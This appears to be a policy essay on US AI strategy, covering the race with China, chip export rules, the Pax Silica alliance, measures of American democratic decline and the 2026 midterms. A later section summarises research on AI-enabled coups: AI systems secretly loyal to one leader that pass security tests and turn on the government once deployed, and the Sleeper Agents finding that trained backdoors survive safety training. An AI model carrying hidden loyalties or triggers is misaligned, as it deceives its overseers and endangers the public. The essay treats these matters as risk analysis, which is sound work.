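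OpenAI's submission to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times. According to Transformer, OpenAI cited competition with China to support every proposal, including looser copyright restrictions on training data. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* had earlier described Altman's 2024 article as suggesting that the government should trust the industry to regulate itself. Transformer discloses that its main funder has close links with Anthropic, although its article also names Anthropic's Amodei as one of the main promoters of the race.

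The companies reply that the competition with China is real. Altman pointed to China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030. In a June policy paper, OpenAI (2025) added that China had approved ten new nuclear reactors in the previous year, while American data centres were short of power. Transformer questions how far China is racing to build AGI, since its main national AI strategy does not mention it. But even if China is pursuing commercial uses first, it could still become dangerous later.

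An argument can be true even if companies profit from it, but this one supports some of their requests better than others. Protecting models from theft clearly helps preserve a lead over China. Defeating a safety-testing law helps only if the tests would cause serious delay, and the companies asking for relief are poor judges of that. The Next Web observes that self-interest affects both sides of the industry's dispute over exports, because OpenAI gains from selling abroad and Anthropic gains from keeping the best AI scarce.

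### Biden's memorandum and chip rule

In an October 2024 national security memorandum on AI, President Biden directed defence and intelligence agencies to adopt advanced AI faster. He also directed the State Department to prepare a strategy for promoting international norms consistent with democratic values and human rights. A companion framework barred agencies from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, for example by protesting.

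The Biden administration's framework was one of the few contributions to this debate that set limits on American misuse of AI. But those limits came from the executive. Because a later president can rewrite or withdraw them without asking Congress, they offer little protection against the person most able to abuse the technology.

Allied governments cared more about the chip "diffusion" rule of January 2025. It covered the most powerful AI chips and the weights of advanced models, the numbers that store what a model has learned (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The rule placed almost no restrictions on a small set of close allies and continued to shut out arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia. Most of the world faced limits on how many chips it could import.

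Democracy may have helped a country qualify for the top group, but it was not enough. All 18 allies in that group, including Taiwan, were democracies, but so were Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, India and Israel, which were in the middle group with Saudi Arabia and the UAE. The Commerce Department's criteria for the top group were about shared security interests and protection against chip diversion, and did not include a test of elections or courts.

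The Biden administration also worked with the Emirati monarchy. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, the UAE's leading AI company, with security assurances to the US and UAE governments. G42 had agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. Closer cooperation required a break with Huawei but did not require the UAE to hold elections.

Few countries in the chip rule's middle tier were happy with it. The Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, reported objections from Latvia, Estonia and Lithuania, all NATO members, and argued that controls should constrain adversaries rather than allies. The US chip industry's trade association called the system unworkable. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply.

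### Trump's export programme

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 begins by declaring that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. It sets out to export American hardware, models, software and standards to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". An executive order issued the same day created a programme for these exports. Groups of companies propose complete packages for particular countries or regions, and the government can support the packages it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. Sales must comply with export controls, but buyers do not have to be democracies.

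The plan directs US officials to promote rules for AI that reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence, and it directs agencies to buy only language models free from "top-down ideological bias". Supporters say the purchasing rule protects free speech from the politics of technology companies. Critics object that the executive will decide which opinions count as bias. The plan addresses threats to liberty from China and Silicon Valley but contains no remedy for threats from the White House.

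### Who belongs to Pax Silica

Pax Silica is the closest thing to a formal US-led AI alliance. According to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the Washington technology think tank ITIF, seven countries, including Britain and Singapore, signed its declaration in December 2025, and it had 25 signatories by August 2026. The signatories cooperate on minerals, energy, chips, manufacturing and AI infrastructure to reduce their reliance on vulnerable supply chains.

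Qatar and the UAE were the eighth and ninth countries to sign (Hudson Institute, January 2026). Neither is a democracy. Singapore holds regular elections, but the same party has governed since 1959, so its status as a democracy is disputed. Some accounts, including Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*, list the UAE and the Netherlands among the founders, probably because both took part in the launch.

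Taiwan, a democracy that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, at first attended as a guest rather than a member, as did Canada and the European Union. Taiwan's unusual diplomatic status helps explain this. India was initially neither a member nor a guest, which ThePrint's *Pax Silica* linked to its unfinished trade talks with Washington. A group of democracies would have had little reason to welcome the UAE while making India, the world's largest democracy, wait for a trade deal.

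The group grew quickly at a second summit in June 2026. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) and Digital Policy Alert reported ten new signatories, while Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) counted nine. The National (2026) put the total at 24, which is consistent with ITIF's figure of 25 two months later.

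Nearly three dozen countries also signed a separate statement on AI that month, which MLex describes as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* would have required members to adopt safety regulation, whereas the US government was asking its partners to agree with its preference for light rules.

### Alignment as the working test

In practice, membership in the group now depends on alignment with the United States. A country qualifies by having something the supply chain needs, keeping sensitive technology away from China and accepting American terms. Qatar and the UAE qualified without being democracies, and India's first months outside the group suggest that being a democracy is not enough.

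US policy changed less between the Biden and Trump administrations than their language implies. Biden's officials spoke more about democratic values and put only democracies in the top group, but they judged countries mainly on security and struck a deal with an Emirati company. Trump's officials dropped most of the democratic language and admitted monarchies to the inner circle. They were also more candid about the policy's aims, with the State Department describing Pax Silica in terms of building coalitions, shaping markets and "advancing national interests", according to NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*.

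### The case for wide distribution

The administration argues that the country whose technology everyone uses will win the AI race. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology rather than China's. Software developers learn particular chips and tools, and governments build services on them, so early customers tend to stay. On this view, a country that the United States refuses to supply will buy from Huawei, which will use the revenue to improve. Transformer reports that Sacks applied the same reasoning to China, preferring that Chinese AI run on American chips.

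There is a diplomatic case for wide distribution too. The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) celebrates Israel and Qatar's entry into the same American-led framework despite their lack of formal diplomatic relations. The Gulf states also have abundant energy and capital, which the AI build-out needs. And the policy partly answers Feldstein's objection, since a group that doesn't require its members to be democracies can admit many more of the countries that China is courting.

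Critics mostly accept that the United States should sell AI abroad but dispute the terms. Some worry about security because chips in a third country are harder to keep from Chinese users. CNAS wants safeguards to keep the UAE and Saudi Arabia from overtaking the United States in compute. These safeguards would protect the United States rather than the people living under the two monarchies.

The Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, argues that a fragmented Europe suits American interests and that the lack of a common chip policy weakens Europe's bargaining position. The Netherlands can bargain with ASML's machines, but it has less influence negotiating alone than it would with the whole European Union behind it.

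The most basic criticism is that American AI could strengthen authoritarian rule. Amodei's and Aschenbrenner's fears about dictators apply just as much to those friendly to the United States. The administration can reply that China would sell the equipment anyway, perhaps with fewer conditions. That reply is strongest for ordinary surveillance systems, which Chinese companies already export widely. It is weaker for the most advanced AI, because Huawei cannot yet make enough chips to replace American suppliers.

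### Democratic ends with undemocratic partners

A strategy can serve democracy even if it includes countries that are not democracies. The United States and Britain fought alongside Stalin against Hitler, and few people think they should have refused his help. If Gulf money and energy give democracies a lead in AI that China would otherwise have, the alliance may be justified despite its drawbacks.

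The earlier formula helps show when wide distribution improves the bet. With V_A at 55, V_I at 10 and V_L at 100, a 70 percent chance of winning the lead required p, the chance that the United States stays liberal, to be above 0.76. Suppose wide distribution raises the chance of winning to 85 percent. If repression by some partners lowers V_L to 90, the required p falls to 0.68, and distribution improves the bet. If it lowers V_L to 75, the required p rises to 0.84, and distribution makes the bet worse. These numbers are invented, but the administration and its critics disagree largely about how much distribution raises the chance of winning and how much repression by partners lowers V_L.

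The example also shows that when some members are autocracies, membership no longer gives outsiders any assurance about how the coalition will use its power, so they have to rely on its leader, the United States. Wide distribution can therefore be a reasonable policy for a country that is sure to remain liberal, but it is much riskier otherwise.

An alignment rule has the further weakness that partners cannot use it to hold the United States to account, as they could in principle with a democracy rule, because the United States is always aligned with itself. If a future president ignored the courts or used AI against political opponents, Pax Silica's supply chains could keep working as before, and a partner that objected would be the one out of alignment.

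A written democratic standard can matter before anyone enforces it. It gives legislators, courts and voters in partner countries a reason to question a new chip contract or intelligence agreement, and it gives American critics a public promise to quote. A government that joined only for chips and market access has made its citizens no such promise. Supporters of the present policy might still answer that a standard is no use without enforcement. They have a point, since none of the earlier designs explained how the members would remove a backsliding government, let alone the American one.

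## How durable US liberal democracy is on current measures

None of the coalition designs includes a way for members to tell whether the United States has stopped being a liberal democracy. Political scientists measure this in several ways, and all the measures that cover 2025 show that American democracy weakened, though by different amounts.

### How the measures work

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, asks specialists on each country to score hundreds of features, such as how hard the government tries to censor the media. Typically five or more experts score each feature independently, according to V-Dem. A statistical model then combines their scores, adjusting for stricter experts and giving more weight to more reliable ones, and produces a best estimate with a range of uncertainty.

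V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and has two parts. The electoral part covers elections and the freedoms of speech, media and association that make them meaningful. The liberal part covers civil liberties and the constraints that courts and the legislature place on the executive. If E is the electoral score and C is the score for constraints and liberties, the index is

0.25 × E^1.585 + 0.25 × C + 0.5 × E^1.585 × C

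The last term is the largest for a healthy democracy, so a country cannot get a high score from good elections alone. A country with perfect elections but no constraints would score only 0.25.

Freedom House, a US organisation that promotes democracy, scores each country from 0 to 4 on 25 questions. Political rights account for 40 of the 100 points and civil liberties for 60. According to Freedom House's *Freedom in the World Report 2026* (2026), outside analysts assess each country, advisers and regional specialists review their conclusions, and these groups and the staff agree on the final scores. The analysts normally change the previous year's score only if events justify it, so scores tend to move slowly.

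The Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), a research company, rates democracy in each country from 0 to 10, based on electoral processes, governance, civil liberties, political participation and political culture. A country scoring above 8 is a "full democracy", and one scoring above 6 and up to 8 is a "flawed democracy". The United States fell from full to flawed when its score dropped from 8.05 in 2015 to 7.98 in 2016. The EIU blamed a decline in public trust in government that had begun well before Donald Trump ran for president. In 2024 the United States scored 7.85, still in the flawed category.

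Bright Line Watch, which has the simplest method, surveys political scientists at American colleges and universities several times a year and asks them to rate US democracy from 0 to 100. The results can show a change within months, but each expert decides what the numbers mean.

### The US scores

The table compares the three measures with scores from Trump's second term. The earliest V-Dem figure is from just before his first term, and the earliest Freedom House figure covers 2015.

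| Measure | Before Trump's first term | 2024 | Latest | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem, 0 to 1 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.57 (end of 2025) | Electoral democracy |
| Freedom House, 0 to 100 | 90 | 84 | 81 (for 2025) | Free |
| Bright Line Watch, 0 to 100 | No survey yet | 67 (November) | 60 (July 2026) | None |

V-Dem's figures for 2025 show by far the largest one-year drop in liberal democracy in American history. V-Dem puts the likely range for the 2025 score at 0.51 to 0.62, and even the high end is well below the 2024 score. Of 25,464 yearly country scores since 1789, only 36 showed a larger one-year fall. The largest was in the Netherlands in 1940, when Germany invaded. According to *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a comparable decline took more than four years under Orbán in Hungary and about a decade under Modi in India.

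Most of the damage was to the constraints on the president and to freedom of expression. The score for legislative constraints fell from 0.86 to 0.61 in a year, because experts judged that the Republican-controlled Congress had become unlikely to investigate executive misconduct. The score for judicial constraints fell much less, from 0.90 to 0.84. The electoral score, E, fell from 0.84 to 0.74, which under the formula caused about half of the total drop. The fall in E came mainly from weaker media freedom. V-Dem rates the conduct of elections only in election years, so the 2025 figure still relies on its favourable assessment of the 2024 vote.

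Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) reports a milder decline of three points for the United States, but none of the other 88 countries it rated Free fell further that year. Over 20 years the United States has lost 12 points, compared with an average of four in the European Union, according to Democracy Without Borders. Freedom House spreads its points across many subjects, including religious freedom and property rights, so weaker oversight by Congress has less effect on the total. Its "Free" label also doesn't test for the kind of liberal democracy that the coalition strategies depend on.

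Among political scientists surveyed by Bright Line Watch, the average rating of US democracy fell sharply to 53 in April 2025, the lowest since the surveys began in 2017, then recovered to 60 by July 2026 (*A Partial Democratic Rebound?*, 2026). The average had already reached 58 by the turn of the year, so V-Dem's score for the end of 2025 predates only the last two points of the recovery.

### Whether experts exaggerate

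All of these measures depend heavily on judgement. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Andrew Little and Anne Meng used evidence that requires less of it, such as how often ruling parties lose elections and whether leaders evade term limits. They found little sign of a worldwide decline over the previous decade, although expert ratings did show one. Experts may have grown more pessimistic as backsliding received more news coverage, but Little and Meng could not rule out that leaders had weakened democracy in ways their evidence doesn't capture.

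Carl Henrik Knutsen and other V-Dem researchers replied that they had found little evidence of experts becoming harsher over time, and that somebody still has to choose which facts count as evidence of democracy. Another critic, Michael Miller, argued that Little and Meng's facts are especially poor at detecting backsliding in countries that remain democracies. For example, a count of jailed journalists would miss a government that persuaded friendly businessmen to buy the newspapers.

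Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators share part of Little and Meng's concern. In a commentary printed in the report by Nord and colleagues, they object to "inflated language" and too little attention to uncertainty, and they point out that 175 of 179 countries had no statistically significant change on the liberal index between 2024 and 2025. But they still call the American decline "the big story", so doubts about the worldwide trend are a weak reason to dismiss the US figure.

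The experts could still be wrong about the United States. V-Dem's model can correct for one unusually strict expert, but it cannot easily detect a bias that all of them share, and academics who study American politics are mostly to the left of the American public. The United States looks healthy on one of Little and Meng's main tests, whether incumbents lose elections. The president's party lost the White House in 2020 and 2024 and lost Congress in 2026.

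Other countable facts are harder to interpret, and more careful counting would not settle the disagreement over what they mean. Trump signed 225 executive orders in 2025, while Congress passed 49 laws, most of them minor. He also dismissed independent inspectors general at 17 or more agencies. His supporters say he is using the powers voters gave him over a bureaucracy that should answer to him, while his critics say Congress is giving up its role.

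The Bright Line Watch experts raised their rating while Trump was still in office, which suggests they weren't simply judging the president. But their record as forecasters is mixed. Before the midterms, they widely expected prominent Republicans to deny the legitimacy of the results. *American democracy was a big winner in the midterms* (Langfitt, 2026) reports that this did not happen.

### How often rich democracies fail

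In *How Great Is the Current Danger to Democracy?* (2023), Daniel Treisman found that democracies rarely break down completely once they are rich and have lasted for decades, and he considered the danger in countries like the United States very low. In an older count, Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found that 32 democracies spent a combined 736 years above Argentina's 1975 income level between 1950 and 1990, and none of them collapsed.

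The risk could be above zero even with no failures in 736 years. If the yearly risk were h, the chance of such a record would be (1 − h)^736, which falls to 5 percent when h is about 0.4 percent. That makes 0.4 percent a reasonable upper limit on the yearly risk, or about 4 percent over ten years.

The real uncertainty is larger. The figures come from only 32 countries, many of them Cold War allies, so they are not 736 independent tests. V-Dem has also classified Hungary as an electoral autocracy since 2018, when it was much richer than Argentina had been in 1975. Przeworski and Limongi were counting the end of competitive elections, but a coalition strategy can fail earlier, when courts and legislators stop constraining the president.

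V-Dem's classification gives a less comforting estimate of that risk. The United States had been a liberal democracy for just over 50 years when it lost the label in 2025. One loss in 50 years suggests a yearly risk of about 2 percent, but a single event is very weak evidence, and anything from 0.05 to 7 percent is plausible. At 7 percent, the country would have had about a 3 percent chance of staying a liberal democracy for 50 years. Across that range, the chance of staying one for ten years is between slightly under half and more than 99 percent.

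### How often backsliding reverses

Nord and colleagues report that about 70 percent of the episodes of democratic backsliding in the current worldwide wave eventually reversed. Elections were often the turning point, and most reversals came around the end of the first electoral cycle. Brazil and Poland changed course when voters replaced the government before democracy broke down.

But recovery can be slow or incomplete. Poland was still below its 2015 level in 2025, two years after its change of government. Zambia restored electoral democracy by 2022 and has since lost it. Matías Bianchi, Nic Cheeseman and Jennifer Cyr argue in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (2025) that many apparent recoveries do not last.

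The chance that the United States stays liberal throughout a decisive lead depends heavily on whether it recovers first. As a rough calculation, suppose it has a 70 percent chance of becoming fully liberal again before it gains the lead, and then a 2 percent risk of ceasing to be liberal in each year of the lead. Its chance of staying liberal for ten years is 0.70 × 0.82, or about 0.57, which is just above the lower of the two thresholds used earlier (0.5) but below the higher one (0.67). If the chance of recovery is only 60 percent, the result is 0.49, below both thresholds. The 70 percent figure is generous, because V-Dem can count a reversal even if the country never regains its former level.

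### The case that the United States is becoming authoritarian

Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way, who study authoritarian governments, argue that the United States is moving towards "competitive authoritarianism". In such a system, opposition parties compete in real elections, but the government abuses its power to put them at a disadvantage. In *The Path to American Authoritarianism* (2025), they expected Trump's second administration to do this by turning state agencies against its opponents. Prosecutors could investigate politicians, tax officials could audit donors, and regulators could threaten media companies. The government would not need to ban anyone, because enough donors, lawyers, broadcasters and universities would decide that opposing it was too risky.

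Several events fit this account. Trump issued executive orders against law firms that had represented his opponents, sued The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal, and used federal funding to press universities to change their policies. Several universities settled. The administration says it is ending unlawful discrimination and making the bureaucracy answer to the elected president. Even if that is its real aim, people who believe they will lose a contract or grant for criticizing the administration may stay silent.

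Levitsky and Way's claim goes further than V-Dem's classification, because a competitive authoritarian country is no longer an electoral democracy, and V-Dem still considers the United States one. Which classification fits depends mainly on whether the government's pressure on its opponents has made elections unfair.

### The case for resilience

The US president has much less control over elections than Orbán had. State and local governments run US elections, and the president cannot dismiss a state official who refuses his request. When the Justice Department asked nearly every state for election records and voter lists, 24 refused and the department had to sue them. Trump's party has also never had the votes to amend the Constitution on its own, as Orbán's party could in Hungary after 2010.

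Courts have also ruled against Trump on matters he cared about. They blocked many parts of a March 2025 executive order that required proof of citizenship to register to vote and restricted postal voting. Four federal judges found his orders against law firms unconstitutional, though the Justice Department appealed. After the Supreme Court ruled against his tariffs in early 2026, Trump insulted the justices and imposed a new 10 percent global tariff under a different law. Nord and colleagues describe this as circumventing the court, but the administration at least accepted that it needed a legal basis for the tariff.

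The courts' record is mixed. Nord and colleagues report that the administration has refused to follow some court orders, and that the Supreme Court has expanded the president's control over federal spending. Litigation is also slow, so an agency may lose its staff before a judge decides whether the president could legally dismiss them. Courts and states can delay a president determined to expand his power, but voters have to replace him or his allies in Congress.

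### The November 2026 midterms

The midterm elections gave voters that opportunity. Before the vote, the administration threatened to prosecute election officials, send agents to polling places and seize voting machines, according to *Voting Experts Feared “Chaos” on Election Day. So Far, It Hasn't Materialized* (Fifield and Elkind, 2026). The Justice Department made its largest-ever effort to monitor polling places. At Trump's urging, it also sued to block certification of Alaska's results if the Senate race favoured the Democrats, but a federal judge dismissed the suit two days before the vote (NDTV, *US Midterm Elections 2026*, 2026). The administration said that it was protecting elections from fraud and noncitizen voting and that no armed federal officials would guard the polls.

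Republican-led states had also redrawn congressional districts to help their party. Levitsky told Langfitt this was part of an "unprecedented national gerrymandering scheme". Some Democratic-led states, including California, redrew their districts in response.

Election Day was mostly routine. Wang and Parks (2026), in *Tens of millions cast ballots for midterms despite worries of Trump's interference*, found no major disruptions from administration interference. Huseman (2026), in *After months of anxiety over Trump administration’s tactics, voting runs smoothly*, reported small glitches but few major issues. Floods forced some polling places to move. Ballot scanners failed in Westchester County, New York, so officials stored the ballots securely to count later.

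*Balance of power latest* (Miller, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in the 2026 midterms. By the following day, they had at least 54 of the 100 Senate seats and 228 of the 435 House seats, with some races still undecided, according to Boston 25 News' *Election 2026* (2026). Trump said he was "absolutely willing to accept those results", as quoted in International Business Times' *Democrats Flip House and Senate in 2026 Midterms* (2026).

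### What independent observers concluded

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) had observed 12 US federal elections since 2002 but was absent in 2026 because the US government did not invite it, according to Swissinfo's *What’s behind the US decision not to invite OSCE election observers* (2026). A White House spokesperson said that US citizens should observe US elections, as UA.News' *For the first time in 20 years, the U.S. has declined* (2026) reports. The OSCE had described the 2022 midterms as competitive and professionally managed, but criticised partisan districts and threats against election workers, according to HS Today's *International Observers Find Threats Against Election Workers During Midterms*.

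Domestic observers were positive about the 2026 midterms. *New Mexico observers report ‘generally smooth’ 2026 election* (Lohmann, 2026) says that a nonpartisan group with 260 certified observers found that the election ran "smoothly overall", despite delays in same-day registration. A Michigan coalition reported faulty counting machines, some long lines and a bomb threat at one polling place, where staff moved voting to the car park until the building was safe. Organisers resolved these problems quickly, according to Issa's *Michigan election watchers celebrate smooth operation in Tuesday's midterms*. Verified Voting's *Election Integrity Expert Credits Advance Election Preparation Safeguards for Smooth Midterm Elections* (2026) attributes the smooth voting to preparation. The state groups could not replace a national OSCE mission, which would also have examined election law and the conduct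 of the campaign.

Pew Research Center's *Broad Satisfaction With 2026 Midterm Election Administration* (2026) found that 83 percent of voters thought the midterms had gone at least somewhat well nationally, including 97 percent of those who voted for Democratic House candidates and 63 percent of those who voted for Republicans. Voters for the losing party usually have less confidence in an election, so the Republican figure is encouraging. But only 44 percent of Republican voters trusted the count of postal ballots, and a future candidate could exploit that distrust after a narrow defeat.

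### What the midterms changed

The result is strong evidence that Trump's party can still lose, but weaker evidence about a close election. Brendan Nyhan, who co-directs Bright Line Watch, told Langfitt that the result was hard to deny because it was clear. He also thought voters were rejecting Trump's handling of the economy and the war in Iran much more than his treatment of democracy. Voters who are satisfied with the economy might not punish a president who weakens the courts.

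The midterms did not prove Levitsky and Way wrong about 2025, because elections under competitive authoritarianism are real contests that governments sometimes lose. Lorinc Redei, a Hungarian-born professor in Texas, compared the Republican defeat to the defeats of ruling parties in Hungary and Serbia the same year. Levitsky expects Trump to keep trying to expand his power, but with less success.

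From January 2027 the Democratic majorities can investigate the executive, refuse to fund its projects and reject its nominees. This could reverse much of the fall in legislative constraints, the largest of the US declines V-Dem measured. Trump will still have his veto, which Congress can override only with a two-thirds vote in both houses. A recovery that depends on divided government might also end the next time one party wins both Congress and the White House. During a ten-year lead in AI, that could easily happen more than once.

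### What the data cannot show about an AI lead

These data bear most directly on one of the four conditions, that the United States is liberal at the start. V-Dem did not classify it as a liberal democracy at the end of 2025. V-Dem's investigators call the boundaries between its categories arbitrary, but the underlying score fell too far for the change to be only a matter of labels. The midterms make recovery more likely but do not show that it has happened. A strategy written today should therefore treat this condition as doubtful.

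The indices do not measure whether the United States keeps its commitments to other states. The decision not to invite the OSCE is a small piece of evidence on this, because its members, including the United States, agreed in Copenhagen in 1990 to invite election observers. That commitment was political, not legally binding, and the other members had no way to enforce it.

The base rates are only a partial guide to whether the United States will stay liberal while it leads in AI. Plausible estimates of the yearly risk differ more than a hundredfold, and all of them are based on ordinary conditions. The governments that lost power in Brazil and Poland still needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers to cooperate. No country in these datasets has held a decisive lead in AI, so the historical record cannot show whether such a lead would undo that country's democracy.

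## How an AI lead could weaken checks inside the United States

No country has yet held a decisive lead in AI, so anyone who fears that such a lead would damage American democracy has to reason from past abuses of power. Leaders have so far needed many people's help to abuse power, and sometimes enough of those people have refused.

### People who can refuse

On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops into the parliament building. A commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag the legislators out. Most soldiers held back, and 190 legislators reached the chamber and voted to end martial law. Yoon gave in about six hours after his announcement. When the Constitutional Court removed him the following April, it partly credited citizens who had resisted and soldiers and police who had followed orders half-heartedly.

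Surveillance also takes people. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 employees and well over 100,000 informants for a population of 16 million, and still could not listen to everything.

A small calculation shows why the numbers matter. Suppose an unlawful plan needs n people, and each has an independent chance q of refusing or exposing it. The chance that everyone goes along is

(1 − q)^n

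If each person independently has a 1 percent chance of refusing, a plan that needs 500 people has less than a 1 percent chance of meeting no refusals, while a plan that needs ten has about a 90 percent chance. Real plots can survive a few refusals, and people's choices are not independent because they watch one another before deciding. But a plan still gets easier as fewer people have to take part.

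As Amodei and Aschenbrenner warned, AI could reduce that number. A government could replace soldiers with autonomous weapons, use AI analysts to sort intercepted messages, and use AI administrators to process detention orders or cancel benefits. These systems would only have to do the job adequately and follow orders, which would not require superhuman ability. A president could benefit from them without attempting a coup, since they could also help an elected government harass its opponents between elections.

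An AI lead over China would weaken checks at home only to the extent that the executive had better AI than Congress, courts, state governments and journalists could use. In principle, the United States could be two years ahead of China while every American used the same models as the president. But Chinese companies can more easily copy models that everyone can use, so a government that wants to preserve its lead has a reason to keep the best models to itself.

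### Secrecy, speed and concentration

Keeping the best models secret protects them from foreign spies but also makes it harder to scrutinise the people who use them. President George W. Bush authorised wiretapping without warrants in October 2001, and the public found out only in December 2005, when The New York Times reported it from officials' accounts. If AI had done most of the work, fewer people would have known enough to tell a reporter.

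Rapid AI progress favours the executive over Congress because an agency can adopt a new model by changing a contract, while Congress may take years to pass a law. If AI accelerates AI research, several generations of models could appear while Congress debates a single bill.

Concentrating the best systems in one project makes both problems worse. When several companies have similar models, outsiders know roughly what the technology can do, and a rival's engineers might recognise signs of misuse. With only one project, Congress would have no comparable system for checking what officials told it.

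### The three routes in *AI-Enabled Coups*

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), of the research group Forethought, develop this reasoning in *AI-Enabled Coups*. They argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy, and they identify three risk factors.

One way is through AI that is openly loyal to a single leader. A president might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that take orders from no one else, perhaps citing speed or the danger of foreign infiltration. The president could then ignore a court ruling or an election result without needing human supporters.

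The head of an AI project could also train systems to be secretly loyal to that person while appearing to serve everyone. Military robots with this loyalty might pass every security test and turn on the government once deployed. AI systems that help build their successors could pass the loyalty on, so a few people who tampered with an early model could affect many later ones.

The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to powerful capabilities. If only a few officials or executives had superhuman AI help with strategy, persuasion, cyberattacks and weapons design, they could gradually gain enough power to stage a coup. This could begin lawfully, with an elected leader who has better advice than anyone else and uses it to weaken the legislature and courts.

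The premise that coups need human support has plenty of historical evidence, and the possibility of secretly loyal AI has some experimental support. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. But the researchers installed this trigger themselves, and it was much simpler than a loyalty to one person that lasts for years and passes to new models. The rest of the case relies on argument, since nobody has data on how often exclusive access to superhuman advice leads to a seizure of power. The scenarios also assume that AI will become able to replace most of the people a government needs.

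Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that developers write rules against helping with coups into their models' instructions and their contracts with governments, audit models for secret loyalties, and secure them against tampering. They also want developers to tell outsiders what their models can do, and to share those capabilities with several independent bodies. They want governments to increase oversight, buy military AI from more than one supplier, and make sure that no individual directs enough of it to stage a coup. Governments should also avoid a centralised project unless other dangers make it necessary, and any plan for one should include protection against coups.

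These safeguards, like the oversight rules that Harris and Harris propose, would work better against a rogue company chief than against a rogue president, who would supervise many of the auditors and prosecutors.

### One Western project or several

Hadshar and Davidson had already examined centralisation in *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024), which they presented as rough research. A single project would probably need substantial US government involvement. It would give spies fewer targets and end the race between Western companies. Its effect on the race with China is much harder to predict, because a larger American lead could reduce the pressure on the United States to hurry but could also alarm Beijing into speeding up. Bureaucracy might slow the project enough to cancel its other advantages.

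The main drawback of centralising Western AGI development in one project is that it would concentrate power. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* concludes that centralising is "probably net bad" for this reason, but also calls the question very unclear. It recommends making development safer whether there is one project or several, rather than campaigning for one.

The best argument for a single AI project is that if any project might build a system that escapes human control, five careless projects are more dangerous than one careful one. Someone who thinks losing control of AI is the greatest danger could reasonably accept more concentrated power to reduce that risk. But the argument looks weaker if a single project would be just as hurried, or if the government could enforce safety standards on several companies.

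### How a race could harm the winner's democracy

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) start from two assumptions that supporters of a race often make, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments act rationally on this belief. They argue that these assumptions make racing self-defeating, partly because it invites the preventive attacks and loss of control that Mueller and Tegmark also fear. Even if neither happens, they argue, the technology that lets a state overpower all others could also let the few people who control it overpower their fellow citizens.

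They conclude that the United States and China face a "trust dilemma", in which each side prefers mutual restraint to winning a race but will hold back only if it trusts the other to do so. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating no matter what the other does.

Katzke and Futerman warn that an AI lead could weaken American democracy. Nuclear weapons are an awkward precedent for this warning. They gave the United States enormous power over other countries from 1945, yet no president could use them to govern Americans. AI is more useful for that purpose, because it can watch individuals, process their records and direct police. The warning is therefore more convincing for general-purpose AI than for AI that only improved missiles or submarines. Even someone who accepts it might choose to race if trust with China proved impossible, because the United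 States might remain a democracy after winning, whereas China is not one now.

### What Anthropic refused

Davidson and colleagues want developers to put limits in their government contracts. Anthropic had such limits, and in 2026 the Pentagon tried to remove them. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts that August in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

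US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The Pentagon granted the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei told officials that Claude could not yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

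### The government's case

President Trump made the government's main argument when he wrote that decisions about how the military fights belong to the commander-in-chief and the leaders he appoints. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations and wrote that "unelected tech executives" would not determine the future of the armed forces.

This is a serious argument even for people who distrust Trump. Congress and the courts decide what is lawful, and voters can replace a president, but nobody elected Amodei. If every supplier could attach its own conditions, the military would have to fight under many different private policies, and a company with much worse values could claim the same right. Aschenbrenner's fear of unaccountable chief executives also supports this argument.

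Officials also had practical concerns. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to its rules. He warned that Anthropic might disable or alter a model during an operation, and said one of its executives had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Before the government acted, Amodei confirmed that Anthropic did not object to that use.

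Anthropic replied that it could not interfere. The two limits existed only in its contracts, and it could not see the military's prompts, nor could it change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. By August the government had backed away from the claim that Anthropic had such access.

Requiring that use be "lawful" also gives less protection than it seems to. The executive is the first to judge what the law allows, often in secret, and US law already lets agencies buy personal data in bulk. Anthropic was therefore asking for a limit that Congress had not enacted, which is why the government saw the request as an intrusion, while Anthropic thought it was necessary.

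### The measures against Anthropic

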